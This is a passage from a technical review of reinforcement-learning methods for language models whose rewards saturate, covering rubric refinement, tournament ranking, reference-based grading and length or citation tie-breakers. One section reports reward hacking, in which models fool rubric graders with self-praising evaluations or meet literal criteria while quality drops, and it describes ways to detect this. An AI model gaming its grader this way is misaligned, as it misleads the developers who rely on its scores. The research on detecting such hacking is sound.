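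The training data could be a third reason. On a set of only solved problems, nearly all failures under Mixed-CUTS come from forcing the model to make unusual choices. On the full MATH set, some problems also produce ordinary failures, and on the hardest ones the unusual choices may lead to a correct solution that the model would have missed. Training on each set with the same length limit and testing rule would separate these explanations.

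Liang and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to its settings. Lowering the probability threshold from 0.03 to 0.01 cut the larger model's AIME25 score from 41.7 to 35.0 percent, and considering nine tokens instead of five cut it to 35.5 percent. Both scores were still above GRPO's. However, the chosen settings were the best of those tried on AIME25 itself, so the 41.7 percent may be somewhat inflated. Yang and colleagues, who were testing Mixed-CUTS as a rival to their own method, found that it lowered the average on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 22.98 to 17.35, which suggests that settings chosen for Qwen3 may not suit other models.

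### Larger models, other tasks and longer runs

The largest model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most have 4 billion or fewer. Kim and colleagues point out that their method matters most for leading models, which have few unsolved problems left, but they tested it only on a model for which harder problems were easy to find. A stronger model may make so few mistakes on old problems that finding them takes too much computation. Negative rollouts avoid this search but require the model to imitate a convincing mistake. A method that works for a small model might also teach a much stronger one very little.

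All the training used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In open-ended writing, it is much harder to produce an answer that is certainly worse in a way worth learning from. If the developer asks for a bad essay and gets one that is only unusual, training will discourage originality.

Repeated runs are also scarce. Yang and colleagues report three seeds for one comparison on one model, and Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs. With so few runs, half-point differences, such as the one between failure prefixes and new medium-difficulty problems, are too small to rank the methods.

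Yang and colleagues also tried recycling prompts as they became saturated. Every ten steps they sampled eight new answers to each remaining problem and moved the problems that the model solved every time into the pool that receives negative rollouts. By step 80 the pool had gained 443 problems, and accuracy on AIME25 had risen from 22.1 to 32.7 percent. They describe no parallel run without recycling, so the rise could have come from ordinary training, and 80 steps are too few to show how often a model can learn from the same problem.

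## Experiments that change the grader: finer reward models, rubrics and rankings

If two mathematics answers both reach the right number, neither can beat the other. Travel plans and medical explanations have no such maximum, because people can usually say what would make a good one better. When scores for these tasks saturate, a developer can change the grader by giving it more demanding criteria or having it compare the answers with one another.

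### Why errors about the best answers cost the most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why a grader needs to be accurate at the top of its scale. They study a model trained to raise a reward *r* while a KL penalty of strength *β* keeps it close to the starting model. In theory, the best trained model gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

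where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's probability under the starting model. The smaller *β* is, the more strongly training favours the highest-scoring answers.

Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imperfect grader uses the same range of scores but gives some of them to the wrong answers. If *Q*(*u*) is the true quality of an answer with score *u*, the average true quality after training is

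$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The weight *w*(*u*) grows exponentially with the score, so the highest scores count the most. At *β* = 0.1, the top tenth of the scale has 63 percent of the weight and the bottom half has less than 1 percent. The table shows the formula's results for a perfect grader, one that reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, and one that reverses the order of the best half.

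| *β* | Perfect grader | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The starting model averages 0.50. In the last column, quality rises and then falls back as training puts more pressure on the reward. This is *over-optimisation*, in which a model's score keeps improving after its real quality starts to decline. Zhang and colleagues also find that a grader that ranks only the best 10 percent of answers correctly gets close to the ideal result at moderate distances from the starting model. If it ranks the best 40 percent correctly, the result is nearly optimal even in the worst case.

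The theorem assumes that a score depends only on true quality and that different qualities get different scores, so it doesn't cover ties or a preference for long answers. The first formula shows what ties would do. If the best 40 percent of answers all get the top score, strong training pressure makes the model choose among them as the starting model would, and average quality approaches 0.8 but improves no further. If the grader instead ranks those answers in reverse order, training pushes the model towards the worst of them, and average quality falls towards 0.6.

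### Writing criteria from two excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics more accurate at the top of the scale. GPT-4.1 first wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, with weights from 1 to 3. Its instructions suggested that a model should fail about half of them. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini then checked each answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met.

Two excellent answers may both meet every criterion. To separate them, the researchers repeated three steps:

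1. Score a pool of answers with the current rubric.
2. Take the two with the highest scores.
3. Have GPT-4.1 identify how they differ and add or refine criteria to capture the difference.

In one medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging, such as a CT scan, to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two met it.

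The answers in the pool came from stronger models, because the model being trained rarely produces excellent ones. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the "diverse" pool had 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of strong models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. In the table, "wins" is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. Experts wrote the criteria for the HealthBench and PRBench benchmarks.

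| Training | General wins | Health wins | HealthBench | Finance wins | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 10.8 | 0.172 | 5.8 | 0.174 |
| Imitating great answers | 29.6 | 25.8 | 0.300 | 26.0 | 0.222 |
| Initial rubric | 29.7 | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 | 0.269 |
| One good pair | 32.8 | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 | 0.269 |
| One great pair | 33.1 | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 | 0.284 |
| Four great pairs | 34.7 | 31.4 | 0.335 | 48.9 | 0.296 |
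| Four great, diverse pairs | 35.1 | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 | 0.302 |

Refining the rubric by comparing great answers helped more than comparing good ones, which helped only a little. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained on the initial rubric or on one refined with a single pair of answers peaked early, and then their win rates and benchmark scores fell quickly. Refining the rubric with four diverse pairs delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

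GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences in preference between two models would not confound the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The gains on HealthBench and PRBench are better evidence that the answers improved.

The researchers also compared the rubrics' preferences between pairs of strong answers with GPT-4.1's. Agreement rose from 40.3 percent with the initial rubrics to 49.2 percent with four great pairs. However, they counted ties as errors, so extra criteria could raise agreement just by breaking ties at random. The training results are therefore stronger evidence than the agreement figures that the new criteria pick out better answers.

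### Harder criteria and better graders

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Several models propose criteria for each prompt, and another step merges them. A model then compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria that separate excellent work from exceptional work. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle an unusual input within a set number of steps?" Under the finished rubrics, even a strong model such as Qwen3-235B averaged only about 0.6, which left plenty of room for better answers to score higher.

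To test each stage, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on successive versions of the medical rubrics.

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Written by one model from the prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With guidelines and a sample answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The harder criteria account for 1.2 of the 5.3 points gained on HealthBench and half of the gain on LLMEval-Med. The rest came from making the criteria more relevant and complete.

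The grader mattered about as much as the rubric. Training with the final rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 66.2 when the grader was gpt-oss-120B, the team's choice, and 60.3 when it was a model with 7 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter grader agreed with people on individual criteria much better than the 7-billion one did, but training with it reached only 62.3. Agreement with people on individual criteria therefore does not fully predict how well a grader will work in training.

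Adding criteria that subtract points for mistakes lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to graders being less accurate on negative criteria. A criterion that should separate answers can do harm if the grader often marks it wrongly.

### A rubric with eight criteria already met

A long rubric can saturate one criterion at a time. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and all eight answers in a group meet the first eight criteria. Four of the answers meet the ninth, and one of those four also meets the tenth.

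| Answers | Criteria met | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | +1.98 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9 | +0.54 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | −0.90 |

The group still provides plenty of training signal, even though its average score of 0.86 looks nearly saturated. If the developer removed the eight criteria that every answer meets, the scores would become 1, 0.5 and 0, but the GRPO advantages would not change. Removing them would make the advantages five times as large with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of the scores.

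Grading errors on the satisfied criteria can still distort the scores. The judge gives 64 marks for these criteria in this group. If it has a 3 percent chance of wrongly failing an answer each time, there is an 86 percent chance of at least one error. Each error lowers an answer's score as much as missing the ninth criterion.

POW3R, a method published in May 2026, shifts training weight towards the criteria that the model can still learn from, which in this example would be the last two. This reduces the effect of errors on the satisfied criteria, but it also weakens the penalty for failing them later. If one of the eight is a warning about dangerous drug combinations, a model might drop the warning to make room for details that now carry more weight. A developer who changes the weights should therefore keep measuring the satisfied criteria and restore their weight if performance slips.

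### When rubric scores rise and quality doesn't

A model can also reach the maximum rubric score by learning to satisfy the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled rubric graders by writing long evaluations that praised their own answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes research by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models met a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell. For example, a model might mention every required fact in a report that is too disorganised to use.

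The training judge alone can't reveal this problem, because the model has learned to score well with it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. If the training judge accepts nine of ten equally weighted criteria, and the stronger judge rejects three of those nine but agrees on the rest, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6. A growing gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and if both judges reward the same superficial features, the gap will stay small.

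Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by building known biases into the judge. They can then see when the reward starts to diverge from real quality and which biases a model finds most easily. Their method shows how a particular bias affects training, but not how common that bias is in ordinary judges.

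*RubricArmor* repairs weak rubric criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of criteria at each step during training, so the rubric varies from step to step.

### Ranking the answers in a group

Some teams have the judge rank a group of answers instead of scoring each one alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained models to plan trips and write research reports using tools such as maps and web search. They describe a problem they call *discriminative collapse*, in which a model's attempts at a task become more alike as it improves, and their scores fall within a narrow range such as 0.8 to 0.9. For one example prompt, they scored the same attempts repeatedly and found that the judge's random variation was about as large as the differences between attempts. GRPO then amplifies this noise when it divides by the small spread of the scores.

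In ArenaRL, the judge sees two attempts side by side, including their reasoning and tool use, and scores each one. It then scores them again with their order reversed, and the method adds the scores from both rounds.

Comparing every pair in a group of *N* attempts takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for a group of 16. ArenaRL uses a knockout tournament, which needs far fewer. A random draw could make the two best attempts meet in the first round, so the method first gives each attempt a seed. One attempt, generated by always choosing the most likely token, serves as a common opponent. With eight attempts, the tournament works as follows:

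1. The judge compares the common opponent with each of the other seven, and the scores give a provisional order from 1 to 8.
2. The first seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on.
3. The winners advance through the semi-finals to the final.
4. Attempts that go out in the same round are ordered by their average scores.

This takes 14 comparisons instead of 28. In general it takes 2*N* − 2, or 30 for a group of 16. The method then converts each rank, counting the best attempt as 0, into a reward:

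$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{N-1}$$

The researchers trained the same model with several kinds of tournament, using groups of eight. They measured how often two judges preferred the model's travel plans to reference plans by strong commercial models, excluding ties.

| Ranking method | Comparisons for eight attempts | Wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking (fine-tuned model before this training) | – | 16.4 |
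| Common opponent only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded knockout scored within half a point of the method that compares every pair, using half the compute. It reached 41.8 percent with groups of 16, while GRPO with single scores stayed at 16.4 percent.

Among completed research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3 percent of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2 percent. But the GRPO model finished only 17 of 100 reports before running out of space, while ArenaRL's model finished 99. Much of the practical benefit therefore came from learning to complete the task.

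The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair, because the judge received only the final answers when scoring for GRPO but also received the reasoning and tool use when ranking for ArenaRL. Some of the gain may come from this extra information.

### Separating the effect of ranking

Pref-GRPO, developed for text-to-image models, helps separate the two effects. It compares every pair in a group and rewards each item with the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of four, an image that beats the other three gets 1, and an image that beats only one gets 1/3. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to travel plans and research reports, with the judge comparing only final answers. Judge calls are for eight groups of 16 attempts, and wins are percentages.

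| Method | What the judge sees | Judge calls | Travel wins | Report wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One final answer | 128 | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Pref-GRPO | Two final answers | 960 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| ArenaRL | Two full attempts | 240 | 35.9 | 54.7 |
| ArenaFlow | Two full attempts | 248 | 55.4 | 69.1 |

GRPO and Pref-GRPO started from the same fine-tuned model, and the same judge graded only their final answers. Pref-GRPO nearly doubled GRPO's win rates, which is the clearest evidence in these studies that comparing answers itself helps. The last two methods started from a model without that fine-tuning, which is why ArenaRL scores lower here than in its own paper.

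ArenaFlow keeps the tournament and has the judge identify the steps that decided each comparison, such as checking a closing time before planning a route. If an attempt has a positive advantage *A*, each decisive step gets an advantage of *A*(1 + *g*), where *g* is between 0 and 1 and is larger for steps that decided later rounds. The judge also writes down useful strategies, and the system adds the most relevant ones to the model's instructions for later tasks.

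The travel result fell from 55.4 to 48.6 percent without the extra credit for decisive steps, and to 41.2 percent without the stored strategies. The largest part of the improvement therefore comes from the advice in those strategies, which a developer could give the model without changing the reward. Three human experts labelled 200 comparisons, and the judge's choice of decisive steps matched theirs fairly well. Its F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and omissions, was 79.5 out of 100.

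### Comparing answers with a fixed reference

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed designs for grading research reports and a later one that worked. In the first, a judge scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 without seeing another report, and about half of the total scores were close to the maximum. Xie and colleagues suspect that judges are generous when they have nothing to compare a report with.

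They then had a stronger "teacher" model write a report for each task, and the judge recorded whether the report from the model in training won, tied or lost against it. The model in training was still much weaker than the teacher, so it lost nearly every time. The scores had moved from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the rewards were as uninformative as before.

In the third design, which they adopted, the judge sees both reports and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If *c* is the weighted total for the candidate and *t* the total for the teacher's report, the score is

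$$\frac{c}{c+t}$$

A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. The method then converts the scores into five reward levels. In the examples below, the teacher's report has a total of 0.80.

| Candidate's total | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.78 | 0.494 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.467 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.429 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.407 | 0 |

The first candidate would have tied under the second design, and the other four would have lost. The new rewards separate all five but ignore most very small differences, so a total of 0.71 would earn the same reward as 0.70. But a report that matches the teacher and one that is far better both get 1. Once the model usually reaches the teacher's level, the reward will saturate again, and the developer will need better reference reports.

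Xie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with this reward, combined with a citation check, substantially improved results on open-ended research tasks but slightly lowered them on two tests of factual questions. They abandoned the first two designs early, so it is unknown how much worse those would have done in a full training run.

### Does ranking train on noise?

The main objection to ranking is that it always produces winners and losers, even when the attempts are equally good. In a group of 16, ArenaRL gives the top-ranked attempt an advantage of +1.63 and the bottom-ranked one −1.63, with equal steps in between. These values are the same whether the best attempt is far better than the worst or a person couldn't tell them apart.

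In pairwise comparisons, as with scores, a consistent bias does more harm than random errors. Scoring each pair in both orders cancels a bias toward whichever attempt comes first, but not a bias toward long answers or confident language.

Some evidence suggests that the models in these experiments learned more than the AI judge's preferences. In ArenaRL's evaluation, the AI judges' verdicts matched people's 73.9 percent of the time. However, that figure comes from comparisons with reference answers, and attempts by the same model are probably harder to tell apart.

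A better test is to train with a judge that isn't used in the evaluation. The evaluation for ArenaFlow used a Claude model and Qwen3-Max, which had also been the training judge. When GPT-5 replaced Qwen3-Max in training, the result on travel plans rose slightly, from 55.4 to 56.8 percent. The gains therefore didn't depend on using the same judge for training and evaluation, although different AI judges may share preferences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that ArenaRL improved the accuracy of place searches in a commercial map service, a task with explicit measures of success.

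One result in *QUEST* supports the objection. Xie and colleagues used rubric scores to choose the better report in each pair and trained the model directly on those preferences. Training was unstable and brought no improvement. They suggest that small differences in rubric scores may not reflect meaningful differences in quality.

None of these experiments shows how often a ranked group contained answers that people would have called equal. Comparing every pair of answers can help detect such groups. In a group of 16, the shares of comparisons won would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 if the judge chose at random, and 0.31 if its ranking were perfectly consistent. If the standard deviation is close to 0.13, the judge probably can't reliably tell most of the answers apart, and the developer could give them all the same reward. A knockout tournament can't provide this check because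 it produces a complete order even when the judge chooses at random. GRPO also removes the difference between random and consistent rankings when it divides by the standard deviation, because this gives both the same spread.

Another precaution is to allow ties. A judge could compare each pair of answers in both orders and declare a tie if its choice changes. Some groups would then provide no signal, which is right when the answers are equally good.

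### Tie-breakers for correct answers

When a verifier passes every answer, a developer can add a second reward, often for brevity, to separate them. Suppose each correct answer earns 1 minus 0.01 per thousand tokens. If four of eight correct answers have 500 tokens and the other four have 700, they earn 0.995 and 0.993 respectively. GRPO turns this gap of 0.002 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had been wrong.

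When every answer in a group is right, making the length penalty smaller doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the change. In a group with one wrong answer, the penalty hardly matters, because the reward gap between right and wrong is much larger. The penalty's influence therefore grows as the model solves more of its training prompts, and late in a run most of the groups may be training the model to write less. The model could learn to leave out checks that easy problems don't need but harder ones do. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

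A penalty can also apply only to very long answers. In training with the *RubricHub* rubrics, answers could have up to 8,192 tokens, and the penalty applied only to those longer than 4,096. This discourages excessive length without rewarding brevity among answers of ordinary length, but it also doesn't break ties between them.

The citation check in *QUEST* is a tie-breaker with more connection to quality. If *s* is the reward from the rubric and *v* the share of checkable citations that support their claims, the total is

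$$R = 0.75\,s + 0.25\,s\,v$$

If two reports both have a rubric reward of 1, a report gets a final reward of 0.975 when 90 percent of its citations hold up and 0.9 when 60 percent do. With the five reward levels used for open-ended tasks, good citations can never lift a report above one with a higher rubric reward. They can at most produce a tie, for example between a report at 0.75 with perfect citations and a report at 1 with no citations that hold up.

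The measure has a loophole because *v* is the share of citations that are sound. A report whose only citation is sound gets the full bonus, while a report with 40 sound citations out of 50 gets 80 percent of it. Training could therefore favour reports that cite less or stick to claims that are easy to support, unless the rubric also rewards thorough sourcing.
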